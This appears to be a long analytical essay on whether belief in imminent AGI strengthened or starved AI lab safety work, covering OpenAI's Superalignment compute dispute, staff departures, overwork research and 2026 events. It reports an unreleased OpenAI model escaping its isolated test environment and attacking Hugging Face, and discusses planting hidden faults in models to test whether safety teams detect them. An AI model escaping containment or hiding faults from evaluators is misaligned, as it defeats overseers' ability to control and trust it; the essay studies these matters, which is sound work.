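A better measure would start with models whose faults somebody already knows. Pistillo and colleagues mention that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to misbehave. A lab could test its safety team every quarter by having an outside group prepare 20 models, plant a hidden fault in each with a probability of one half, and ask the team which ones were faulty. A team that got 12 right would have shown little, since someone guessing would do at least that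 well about a quarter of the time, but 15 right would be hard to put down to luck. If the outside group always used the newest models, which are better at recognising tests, a steady score from year to year would mean that safety research was keeping up with the models.

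## Case reports from AI labs up to 2025

There is no known public measure of how much safety research a lab produces, so the closest evidence on how belief in imminent AI affects that research comes from accounts of particular teams. Most concern OpenAI between 2023 and 2025, and former employees and anonymous sources supplied much of the detail.

### How labs try to turn belief into action

Labs have used at least six methods to make staff take advanced AI seriously, or to act on the belief that it is coming:

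- Leaders give talks. When Sutskever told OpenAI's researchers in 2023 about the bunker he planned, he assured them that entering it would be optional, as Hetzner and Ivanova report.
- Colleagues read and discuss. Frontier-lab researchers told Field, Douglas and Krueger that they regularly discussed AI improving itself, though little is public about what any lab's reading groups read.
- People play through scenarios. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, runs games about the arrival of AGI, and some of the players have come from frontier labs.
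- Companies set up dedicated teams. Google DeepMind has an AGI Safety and Alignment team, which grew by more than a third in 2023.
- Companies pledge computing power. OpenAI promised a large amount of it to safety research in July 2023.
- Companies write safety policies. Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, and Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. Both call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities.

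Talks, discussions and games can change what people believe without changing the budget. A written policy is supposed to affect decisions even when staff are busy or have stopped worrying. Anthropic's policy seems to have affected a decision in May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft of the model and its misuse for weapons, although it had not established that the model needed them. No one has documented as clear an effect from a talk. But Anthropic wrote the policy, judged its own model against it and can revise it.

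Some staff have doubted that their lab's beliefs affect its precautions. For a report commissioned by the US State Department, the company Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that one lab employee said safety was lax because their lab did not want to slow down work on more powerful systems. Another said their lab could not reliably contain an AGI, even though the lab thought AGI might arrive soon. Gladstone did not identify the labs, and people with worries had more reason to confide in it than people without them.

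### OpenAI's four-year plan

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, seemed far off but could arrive within the decade. They expected existing methods of making AI do what people intend to fail once AI became much smarter than people, because those methods rely on people judging its behaviour. Their new team, Superalignment, aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years and to produce evidence that would convince other researchers it had done so.

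The team planned to automate some of this work by building an AI roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then using vast amounts of computing power to multiply its output. The team would first train this AI on tasks that people find hard to judge, with help from other AI systems. Next, it would search the AI's behaviour and inner workings for problems. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

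This is an early version of the "crunch time" plan that Cotra described in 2026. It makes safety research depend on capabilities research, because the team could not automate its own work until somebody built a model good enough to do it. So someone very worried about superintelligence could join this team and have a professional reason to want better models soon.

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. This was a fixed amount, so its share of the company's computing power would shrink as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power when it made the pledge, the pledge could have meant 20 units in each of the four years or 20 units spread over all four.

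| Year | Total capacity | Share if the team gets 20 units a year | Share if it gets 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Over the whole period, the team would have received about 5% of OpenAI's computing power on the first reading and about 1% on the second. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to one person familiar with the team's work, nobody ever explained which reading was right. The company might also have meant to provide 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

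In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superintelligence. When GPT-4 was trained on answers to language tasks from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it did the tasks better than the weaker model, though not as well as it could have if trained on correct answers. In June 2024, after the team had closed, OpenAI published work by Sutskever, Leike and others that broke down GPT-4's internal activity into millions of patterns, some of which people can interpret.

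### Refused requests for chips

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never gave it anything close to the promised 20%. The company set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings. According to these sources, executives routinely turned down the team's flex requests, and the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

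OpenAI could have argued that it still had three years to deliver the computing power. That argument became much weaker when it closed the team after ten months, although the company said it was spreading the work across other teams, which would also have needed computing power.

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then backed Altman's return. Sutskever never came back to work and, according to the sources, had no part in directing the team after that. They thought he was the only person on it with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. But one source said the problems had existed from the beginning, in which case the board crisis can't fully explain them.

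Kahn's report also doesn't compare Superalignment with other teams. If executives refused 80% of Superalignment's flex requests and 75% of other teams' requests, the team mostly suffered from a general shortage of chips. If they refused only 20% of other teams' requests, they were treating Superalignment as a low priority.

### The departures of May 2024

Sutskever and Leike announced in the same week of May 2024 that they were leaving. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Leike gave his reasons publicly, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports. He wanted the company to put much more of its effort into preparing for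 the next generations of models, including work on security and monitoring.

Sutskever, by contrast, wrote in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", according to Fortune (2024). Two years later he testified in a California court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes a 52-page document he had compiled on Altman's alleged dishonesty. He had been gathering this material before Altman's firing, so his farewell message probably left out a good deal.

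Departing OpenAI employees had a financial reason not to criticise the company, because it required them to sign an agreement that let it take back shares they had already earned if they did. Altman said he had not known about this provision and was embarrassed by it, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its exit paperwork. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, refused to sign. *OpenAI Exodus* reports that he gave up shares that made up 85% of his family's net worth. Giving them up is strong evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right about the company.

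Kokotajlo later estimated that half of OpenAI's AI safety staff had left within several months (Fortune, 2024). Kahn counted at least six safety researchers from various teams who had left, besides Sutskever and Leike. The two figures are hard to compare because they depend on who counts as safety staff.

Altman and Brockman replied that safety work had to keep increasing to match the stakes of each model, and that it was fine if this delayed releases. They favoured testing the models under development over theoretical work on how to make much more powerful ones safe. Later that month OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee, led by Altman, to make recommendations on all its projects (Fortune (2024)).

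In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered whether safety researchers might do better inside the wider research group than isolated in their own team, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can probably get access to it sooner and influence its design, but their new manager may also assign them other work.

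### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, in the same week that Sutskever and Leike left. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarises reporting by *The Washington Post* that members of the safety team felt pressured to fit a new set of tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) adds that OpenAI had earlier promised the White House rigorous safety testing.

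According to Windows Central, an OpenAI spokesman acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but insisted that the company had not cut corners. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes a much longer testing effort, in which more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tried successive versions of the model from early March to late June.

These accounts are compatible. The outsiders started about two months before the launch and continued for more than a month after it, while the complaint concerned one set of internal tests. A hurried test of the final version might also be acceptable if an earlier version had scored far below the level that would worry the company. The order of events seems hardest to defend. Testers most need protection from pressure when a bad result would be expensive and embarrassing to report, as it was once the date was fixed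 and the invitations were sent.

The GPT-4o launch is weaker evidence about belief in AGI. OpenAI launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, and a company with no interest in AGI might also have hurried to get ahead of a competitor. The rush resembles the races between structural biologists more than it resembles work hurried by a researcher's private sense that time is short.

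### Two more teams close

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised the company on whether it and the world were ready for AGI. He left in October 2024, and OpenAI divided most of the team among other groups. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified in 2026 that the team had been particularly worried about a few companies controlling a disproportionate share of AI capability, Piedmont Exedra reports.

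In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He was leaving because he wanted to publish more freely and be less biased, and because he had already given executives most of his advice. He still called OpenAI an exciting place to work, expected it to invest more in safety, and encouraged most people who could work there to do so.

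Brundage also had a strong sense that "feeling the AGI is easier to achieve in industry", but he wasn't sure why. He doubted that secret knowledge was the explanation, because the public could already use models nearly as capable as those inside the labs. This is some evidence against the view of researchers who credit their shorter timelines to what they have seen at work, though Brundage was writing a year before those interviews and the gap between public and internal models may have widened.

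Brundage arranged to pass some projects to Joshua Achiam's Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI had created in September 2024 to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone. By February 2026 the company had disbanded that team as well and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist" and said he would pursue the same mission in that role (Panda, 2026, *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*).

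OpenAI closed three such teams in under two years, which shows that they were easy to dissolve. It is unclear whether the company did less safety work in total, because nobody outside it knows what the reassigned staff did next. Long-term questions were probably the most likely to be neglected, because researchers on product teams have urgent problems to solve first.

### An engineer's year at OpenAI

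Calvin French-Owen joined OpenAI as an engineer in May 2024, the month the Superalignment team closed, and left in June 2025 without any quarrel. His essay about that year, which Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos* quotes at length, describes the company growing from about 1,000 people to more than 3,000. When he asked for the next quarter's roadmap, someone told him there wasn't one. Researchers started projects without asking permission, and others joined if the work looked promising.

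*Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that a team of 17 worked very long hours to build and launch Codex, an AI coding assistant, in seven weeks. One member of the team wrote that he had never seen such a pace at any other organisation. Three or four separate prototypes of Codex had already been circulating inside the company. He also wrote that the main software system had become "a bit of a dumping ground".

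The freedom and speed fit Van den Steen's model of shared beliefs, but the competing prototypes fit less well because the model predicts fewer experiments. People who share a goal may still disagree about how to reach it. It isn't clear from French-Owen's account whether the duplicated work was wasteful or an efficient way to find the best design.

According to a description of model training quoted by Willison (2025), most ideas start as small experiments, and researchers put them into a larger training run only if the results look promising. This gives the company some protection against wasted training runs, but it wouldn't catch a safety problem that appears only in the large model.

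French-Owen found OpenAI more serious than outsiders might expect, and he thought people there cared about doing the right thing. He saw more attention to practical risks, such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons, than to theoretical ones, such as AI seeking power. He arrived after many of the people most worried about theoretical risks had left, and he worked on a product, so he was unlikely to meet those who remained. His account is consistent with a change in the direction of safety work, but he could not compare the company he saw with how it was before May 2024.

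### Did conviction build the safety team or starve it?

Belief in superintelligence probably expanded OpenAI's existing safety work more than it created new work. OpenAI gave that belief as its reason for forming a new safety team, but it already had an alignment team, whose members joined the new one. The new team added recruits, a deadline, a promise of computing power and OpenAI's chief scientist, Sutskever, who made the team's work his main research.

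On another reading, the same conviction contributed to the race that left the team short of resources. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared what AGI might do and thought a non-profit would be a more trustworthy developer than Google. In doing so, they gave Google a competitor. Brundage explains that companies in such a race cannot verify one another's precautions, so people assume that their rivals will cut corners on safety and are then more willing to do the same.

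This second reading is harder to support because Leike complained about products, and a company can want a successful product whatever it thinks about AGI. French-Owen compared early OpenAI to Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb, but one that had accidentally produced the most viral consumer app in history. A company with a hugely popular chatbot will be short of chips even if its staff think AGI is a century away. It would help to know whether the chips went to training more powerful models, which would make the race to AGI a plausible cause, or to answering ChatGPT users, which would make ordinary commerce a plausible one.

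Both readings could be correct. Suppose that without a strong belief in AGI, a lab would have had 100 units of computing power and used 2 for safety research. With that belief, it attracts enough investment to buy 1,000 units and uses 10 for safety research. The belief has increased safety research fivefold but halved its share of the total. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much more safety research is needed because of the extra 892 units of other work.

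A third explanation perhaps fits the evidence at least as well. Sutskever's fears about AGI contributed to his distrust of Altman, and so to the attempt to fire him. When that failed, the team lost the one person who could defend its budget. In this account, belief in AGI damaged safety research by contributing to a fight among people who all expected AGI but disagreed about what to do, as Van den Steen's reasoning would predict. The main evidence against this explanation comes from the source who said the shortage began in the team's first days.

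The Decoder mentions another theory, that OpenAI had overestimated the risk from AGI. If its leaders had concluded this, closing the team would have been reasonable, and a loss of conviction would explain it. Their public statements give this theory little support, since Altman and Brockman wrote that the future would be harder than the past.

### Gwern on losing the believers

The departures may also have harmed OpenAI's capabilities research. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Is OpenAI OK?*, argues that in 2020 the company beat better-funded rivals because its people had the taste to bet on making language models much larger when almost everyone else ignored the idea. Several of them, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, also worked on safety.

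Safety research has often turned out to improve capabilities. Training models on people's judgements of their answers began partly as safety work and later made chatbots far more useful. Critics have used this pattern to argue against safety research. Gwern argues from the same pattern that a company that wants better models should hire safety researchers, and that one that drives them out sacrifices its own future progress.

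He doesn't expect the damage to show quickly. Once everybody knows that larger models work better, a company with money and competent engineers can go on building them for years, and it will look healthy as its revenue grows. He expects the company to get into trouble when the next major idea comes along and nobody there recognises it.

Events since then don't support the simplest version of this. After Amodei and others left around the start of 2021 to found Anthropic, OpenAI produced ChatGPT and GPT-4. In September 2024, four months after Sutskever and Leike left, it released o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering, which was arguably the next major idea. In Epoch AI's 2026 test of AI research, an OpenAI model did better than one from Anthropic. Gwern could reply that work on o1 began before the departures, and that he predicted a slow decline. But if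 years of success are compatible with a hidden decline, it is hard to say what would prove him wrong. He also allows that OpenAI may be fine.

Rivals gained from the departures. Leike went to Anthropic, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined him there in August 2024 (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI's loss was therefore not necessarily a loss to safety research as a whole. The argument also conflates belief with ability. The people Gwern names were exceptionally good researchers, so losing them would have hurt any lab, whatever they believed about AGI.

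### Why these cases cannot settle the matter

People who resign in protest have a reason to describe their employer in a way that justifies leaving, and some, like Leike, then work for a competitor. People who stay own shares and want to keep their jobs. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or shares, so readers can't judge how much each source was in a position to know. The exit agreements discouraged people who left from speaking out, and nobody knows how many complaints they prevented. Brundage and French-Owen, who left on good terms, are kinder to OpenAI than Leike or Kokotajlo.

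The effect of belief in imminent AGI at OpenAI is hard to isolate because too much happened at once. Within about eighteen months the company released ChatGPT, took on huge commercial demand, set up the Superalignment team, fired and rehired its chief executive and lost its chief scientist. Any of these could have changed how much computing power safety researchers received. More testimony from former staff would not solve this problem, and there is no otherwise identical lab with staff sceptical about AGI to compare with OpenAI.

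The cases are also skewed, because journalists are more likely to report on a safety team that closes amid resignations than on one that gets its chips and keeps its staff. Google DeepMind's leaders also expected AGI, and its safety team was growing during the same period, but journalists wrote far less about it. Comparing it with a team that closed would require both labs' quarterly computing budgets and records of refused requests, for safety teams and all other teams, starting before 2023.

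## Working hours, strain and output

The team that built Codex in seven weeks worked very long hours, and leaders and staff at several other AI companies described similar schedules in 2025 and 2026. Long hours are the most visible result of urgency and are easier to count than ideas or missed errors, though most of the published figures are people's own estimates.

### From 60 hours a week to 90

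In February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had come out of semi-retirement to work on AI, sent a memo to the staff behind Gemini, the company's main family of AI models. He recommended being in the office at least every weekday and called about 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity", according to AIwire's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks in AGI Race* (2025). He added that some people who work much longer "can burn out or lose creativity". The memo did not change Google's official attendance policy.

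Some start-ups put the same message in their job advertisements. Lovable, which makes an AI tool for building apps, told applicants to expect long hours and to thrive under urgency, "with AGI timelines approaching". Orosz (2025) quotes this advertisement in *The Pulse #142* and gives other examples, such as the coding company Cognition, which expects more than 80 hours a week. He thinks many founders believe that the first company to build AGI will use it to improve itself and then dominate the industry, which would make a few months of exhaustion worthwhile. Orosz doubts this forecast and asks what happens to a sprint meant to last months if AGI takes years.

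Olson and Bobrowsky (2025) reported in *The Wall Street Journal* article *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* that top researchers and executives at the largest labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week, and that several compared the work to war. According to Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025), such hours seem limited to a small group of sought-after experts, some of whom earn seven figures.

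In August 2026 the BBC published accounts from less prominent staff, summarised in TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder* (2026). Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that major pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. A former technical employee of OpenAI worked at least 70 hours most weeks. Neither company responded to the BBC, and people with unusual hours are probably more likely to talk to a journalist, so these figures are a poor guide to the average.

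### Belief, deadlines, money and fear

In his memo, Brin justified longer hours by saying that competition had "accelerated immensely" and that "the final race to AGI is afoot". Fortune (2025) also cites rivalry with China, which became more pressing for American labs after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model about as good as some of theirs. A manager at a company with no view on AGI could have written most of the memo.

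The former OpenAI employee now works 50 to 60 hours a week at another AI start-up, and longer before releases. Deadlines and the change of employer seem to explain this pattern better than belief in AGI, since belief alone should keep hours long between launches and at any company, though this person may also have changed their mind about AGI. OpenAI held regular "crisis meetings" and harsh performance reviews that could end in sudden layoffs.

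Fear of losing a job also appears in the accounts from Meta, where workers spoke of being "drafted" into AI teams and one former employee said that anyone who refused had to quit. At Google, the engineer Amin Shali blamed a shortage of equipment. He said the company had moved processors and memory to AI projects, so other systems failed more often and engineers stayed up all night to fix them. His own sleep improved after he left. These pressures could lead people to work at night whether or not they expected AGI.

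Money can motivate the same long hours as belief in imminent AGI. Orosz thinks few people would work 80 hours a week indefinitely for less than a 40-hour job pays, but that most would do it for one to three years for $10 million. An engineer who expects a buyout in three years may therefore work the same hours as one who expects AGI by then. Some people also enjoy the work. A retired software engineer told Orosz that her generation had pulled all-nighters over computers in the 1970s.

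AI tools may also lengthen the working day. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reports an analysis of 9,140 office workers by ActivTrak, which sells workplace-monitoring software. In that analysis, AI users' working days spanned up to 90 minutes longer. Busy people may adopt AI sooner, and a longer span can include longer breaks. But separate research from Berkeley suggests that workers with AI take on more tasks, which fits what lab employees told the BBC about having to produce more.

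One person's motive for working long hours can also create another's. An engineer who thinks AGI is fifty years away may work every weekend because her director thinks it is two years away and has set deadlines accordingly. A survey comparing the hours of believers and sceptics on that team would show no difference, even though the director's belief caused all of the extra work. It would be better to compare similar teams whose directors have different timelines.

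### What longer weeks produced in munition factories

The effect of longer hours on research depends on what people get done in the extra time, whatever their reason for working it. Much of the best evidence is more than a century old. When the First World War began, the British government suspended its limits on hours in arms factories, and weeks of 70 to 90 hours became common. A government committee then sent investigators to find out whether the longer hours produced more shells.

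In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014), the economist John Pencavel reanalysed their records, using 122 weekly observations, mostly from 1916, of four groups of workers, about 210 people in all. The records give the hours people actually worked, excluding absences, meals and interruptions. Most of the workers earned piece rates, so the factories had counted their output carefully.

Below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Above 49 it rose more and more slowly, reached its maximum at about 63 hours and then fell, so that people produced about as much in 70 hours as in 56. A simple formula reproduces these results for weeks of 49 hours or more:

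output = *h* − (*h* − 49)²/28

where *h* is the number of hours and one unit of output is what a worker produced in an hour of a shorter week.

| Hours in the week | Output in the week | Gain from one more hour |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 49 | 1 |
| 56 | 54.3 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 55.7 | 0.2 |
| 63 | 56 | 0 |
| 70 | 54.3 | −0.5 |

Brin's 60 hours is close to the workweek that maximizes each person's weekly output. If "productivity" means output per hour, the best week for these workers was 49 hours. Going from 50 hours to 60 would take 20% more time and yield about 11% more output.

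The shape of the curve is uncertain because few of the weeks were very long. When Pencavel fitted a single rate of return to all weeks of 49 hours or more, a 10% longer week went with only about 1.7% more output (interval roughly 0 to 3.5%), according to *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?*, a digest of the research by the company soon.works. By both methods, the extra hours yielded much less than the first 49.

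For the same total hours, munition workers produced about 10% less in weeks when they worked on Sunday. Pencavel estimated that 48 hours over six days yielded slightly more than 70 hours over seven. Allwork.Space's *AI Promised a Four-Day Workweek* (2026) notes that lab staff reported working through the weekend during their 90-hour pushes. The longest week in the munition data was 72.5 hours, so the data cannot show what anyone produces in 90.

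A long week may also reduce the next week's output. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, compared output with hours in neighbouring weeks and argued that people do worse after a week that leaves them too little time to recover. If so, a lab that counts what a team achieves during a push, but not in the month after it, would overestimate the benefit.

### Whether researchers tire in the same way

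Hours at the factories varied with military orders, illness, holidays and shortages of material, and some of these could have affected output directly. Pencavel also thinks his figures may understate fatigue. People whom long hours had made ill were absent from the data, and workers may have pushed through tiredness because of the war. Lab staff who compare their situation to war may do the same, and might keep going longer than most office workers before their output visibly fell.

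Munition workers also needed their employer's permission to move to another munitions firm. AI researchers can leave much more easily, so long hours may lead experienced people to leave a lab as well as tiring those who stay. The wartime figures hardly reflect such departures.

However, an extra hour of research can be worth far more than an extra hour at a lathe. If a training run fails at two on a Sunday morning, an engineer who restarts it within minutes may save a day of expensive computing time. The former OpenAI employee described going in at weekends partly to "make sure things aren't broken". This is a good reason to have somebody on duty, but a rota would achieve that without making everyone work seven days a week.

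A 2017 study by Collewet and Sauermann covered 33,123 working days of call-centre agents. When the same agent worked 1% longer in a day, they handled about 0.9% more calls. Unlike in the munition factories, there was no threshold beyond which extra time yielded far fewer additional calls. This study did not randomise hours either. Taking calls is closer to office work than making shells is, but researchers also have to choose which problems to work on, which call-centre agents do not.

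Creative project work is a closer match to AI research. The psychologist Teresa Amabile and her colleagues asked 177 people in 22 project teams at seven American companies to keep daily diaries, which produced more than 9,000 entries. Participants rated their time pressure, and the researchers looked in the diaries for signs of creative thinking, such as noticing something new or generating ideas. Amabile, Hadley and Kramer reported in *Creativity Under the Gun* (2002) that people were 45% less likely to think creatively on days of the most extreme pressure. The effect seemed to carry over to the following days.

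People tended to feel more creative on high-pressure days, though their diaries showed less creative thinking then. Similarly, programmers in METR's 2025 trial felt they were working faster when they were working more slowly. So a researcher's feeling that she does her best thinking during a sprint is weak evidence that she does.

The exception was a kind of day that Amabile and her co-authors described as being on a mission. People could think creatively under high pressure if they saw why the work was urgent and important and could concentrate on one task for much of the day without interruption. Such days were rare. People under pressure more often dealt with scattered tasks, many meetings and sudden changes of plan.

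This finding is probably the most useful one for a lab whose staff feel the AGI. Their shared conviction can supply the sense of mission, but someone still has to protect their time, which crisis meetings and forced transfers disrupt. The study was observational, so harder projects might have caused both the pressure and the lack of ideas. It also measured pressure rather than hours, and a team working 45 hours a week could be under more pressure than one working 60 hours on a problem it finds absorbing.

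### Stress at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that several of its staff had taken leave or had professional counselling because of mental-health difficulties. Four people familiar with the matter attributed these difficulties to intense rounds of testing before companies released new models, and to the unexpectedly fast spread and improvement of the technology. *Are We Making a Monster?* (Lee, 2026) summarised the story for a Korean newspaper.

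Only the second reason has much to do with beliefs about AGI, since the first could also exhaust accountants at the end of a tax year. The two may also make each other worse, because a person who has just watched a model do something alarming still has to finish testing it on a tight deadline.

The content of the work could itself be a strain. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts spending a Tuesday getting a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. Someone who does this every week might become distressed even with no opinion on when AGI will arrive.

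Lee also describes anxiety and burnout among people who build AI models, and the article's headline mentions developers taking sick leave and resigning. Some resignations are protests, so a count of departures would not measure burnout. Strain at labs is not new. In October 2024 the AI researcher Felix Hill published an essay about it, *200Bn Weights of Responsibility*, and traced it to the boom that followed ChatGPT. He wrote that the boom had raised salaries and had also brought its own stresses.

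### Testing to someone else's timetable

AISI gets access to several frontier models before their release. This lets it find problems while developers can still fix them, but the testers' busy periods then depend on the developers' launch dates.

Suppose an institute has 20 people who can run certain tests, testing each model takes 100 person-days, and labs allow ten working days. Testing two models in the same fortnight would occupy all 20 people full time. If three were on sick leave, the other 17 would have to work 47 hours a week instead of 40 to finish on time. That is within the range where munition workers' output rose in proportion to their hours.

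If a third lab then brings its launch forward into the same fortnight, the 17 would need to work 71-hour weeks. If they tire as the munition workers did, their output would peak at 63 hours a week, and even then they would finish only about four-fifths of the tests. They would have to drop some tests, do them all less carefully or ask a lab to wait. Longer weeks might also put more people on leave before the next round.

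Experiments on deadlines suggest that haste increases errors. Customers often notice an overworked product team's mistakes, but when an exhausted evaluator misses a dangerous ability in a model, the report is the same as if the model lacked that ability. The error could remain hidden until somebody misuses the model.

Experienced evaluators are also hard to replace. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, drawn partly from leading labs. Edaily (2026), a Korean newspaper, counts about 200 people working on AI safety evaluation in Britain, 34 in the United States and 6 in South Korea, where one person's leave reduces the national team by a sixth. Even if AISI spent its entire annual budget of £66 million on 200 people, it would have £330,000 for each, much less than the top researchers at AI companies earn. A new recruit with the right degree may also take months to learn how models behave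 when they detect a test.

### Separating overwork from dread

Nobody has published a rate of sick leave at AISI or any frontier lab. If "several" means six of about 200 people in a year, the rate is 3%, which might or might not be unusual for a demanding public-sector job. A fair comparison would use government staff of similar age who do equally urgent work on another subject, such as computer security. The number of staff who have counselling is even harder to interpret, because it also rises when an employer offers good support and people feel able to use it.

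The reports of 90-hour weeks also omit how many experiments the teams completed, how many they had to repeat, and what they achieved in the weeks afterwards. Orosz noted in 2025 that Cognition's AI coding tool was among the least mentioned in his survey of engineers, despite the company's extreme hours. This shows that long hours don't guarantee success, but a start-up's popularity depends on many other things.

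AISI could use the timing of model releases to help separate the effects of overwork from those of dread. Its evaluators' workload rises before a release and falls afterwards, while their beliefs about AGI probably change less from week to week. The institute could record hours and sleep before and after releases, and have a second team recheck a random sample of test results without knowing when the first team produced them. More errors before releases would point to overwork. To detect an effect of dread, AISI could compare error rates for minor releases with those for models much more capable than their predecessors, provided that both required the same amount of testing in the same time.

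## Case reports from 2026: when alarm reached company decisions

In 2026, two years after the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for slower development, and both companies delayed models. Their staff had voiced a good deal of alarm by then. But OpenAI had also lost control of some of its own AI agents, and the US government had begun to intervene in releases, so the order of events matters in judging whether staff alarm influenced the companies' decisions.

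### A break-out and an open letter

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped the isolated computers where the company was testing it and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

About a week after the news came out, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to control the results, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, and they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

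akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a plain-text copy of the list, counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Willison later gave the total as 1,324. Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of people who list each company as their employer on LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes his figures.

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
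|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares don't reliably show how many employees are afraid. Some frightened employees may not have seen the letter in its first day, or may have found it too weak. The wording also let people with different fears sign the same letter. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that "emerging risks" could mean models breaking out of their enclosures or machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and worth accepting to get more signatures.

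Company leaders also backed the letter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing was therefore probably not very risky at either company, though nearly a quarter of the first signatories still withheld their names.

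John Schulman, now at the start-up Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. If people can hide their doubts to fit in, as Li and Van den Steen's theory allows, a public list of signatories lets each of them see how many colleagues share the worry.

Some of the signatories' comments describe feelings as much as forecasts. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that the speed of progress keeps surprising her, "no matter how often I update my predictions". By Carlsmith's reasoning, if she can predict that she will be surprised, her forecast should already account for it. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but wrote that "right now I kind of wish it was harder". It would be useful to know whether he now puts less effort into finding them.

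### The same fear, opposite decisions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay, *An Alien Mind*, in which he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned of AI agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread beyond human control (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

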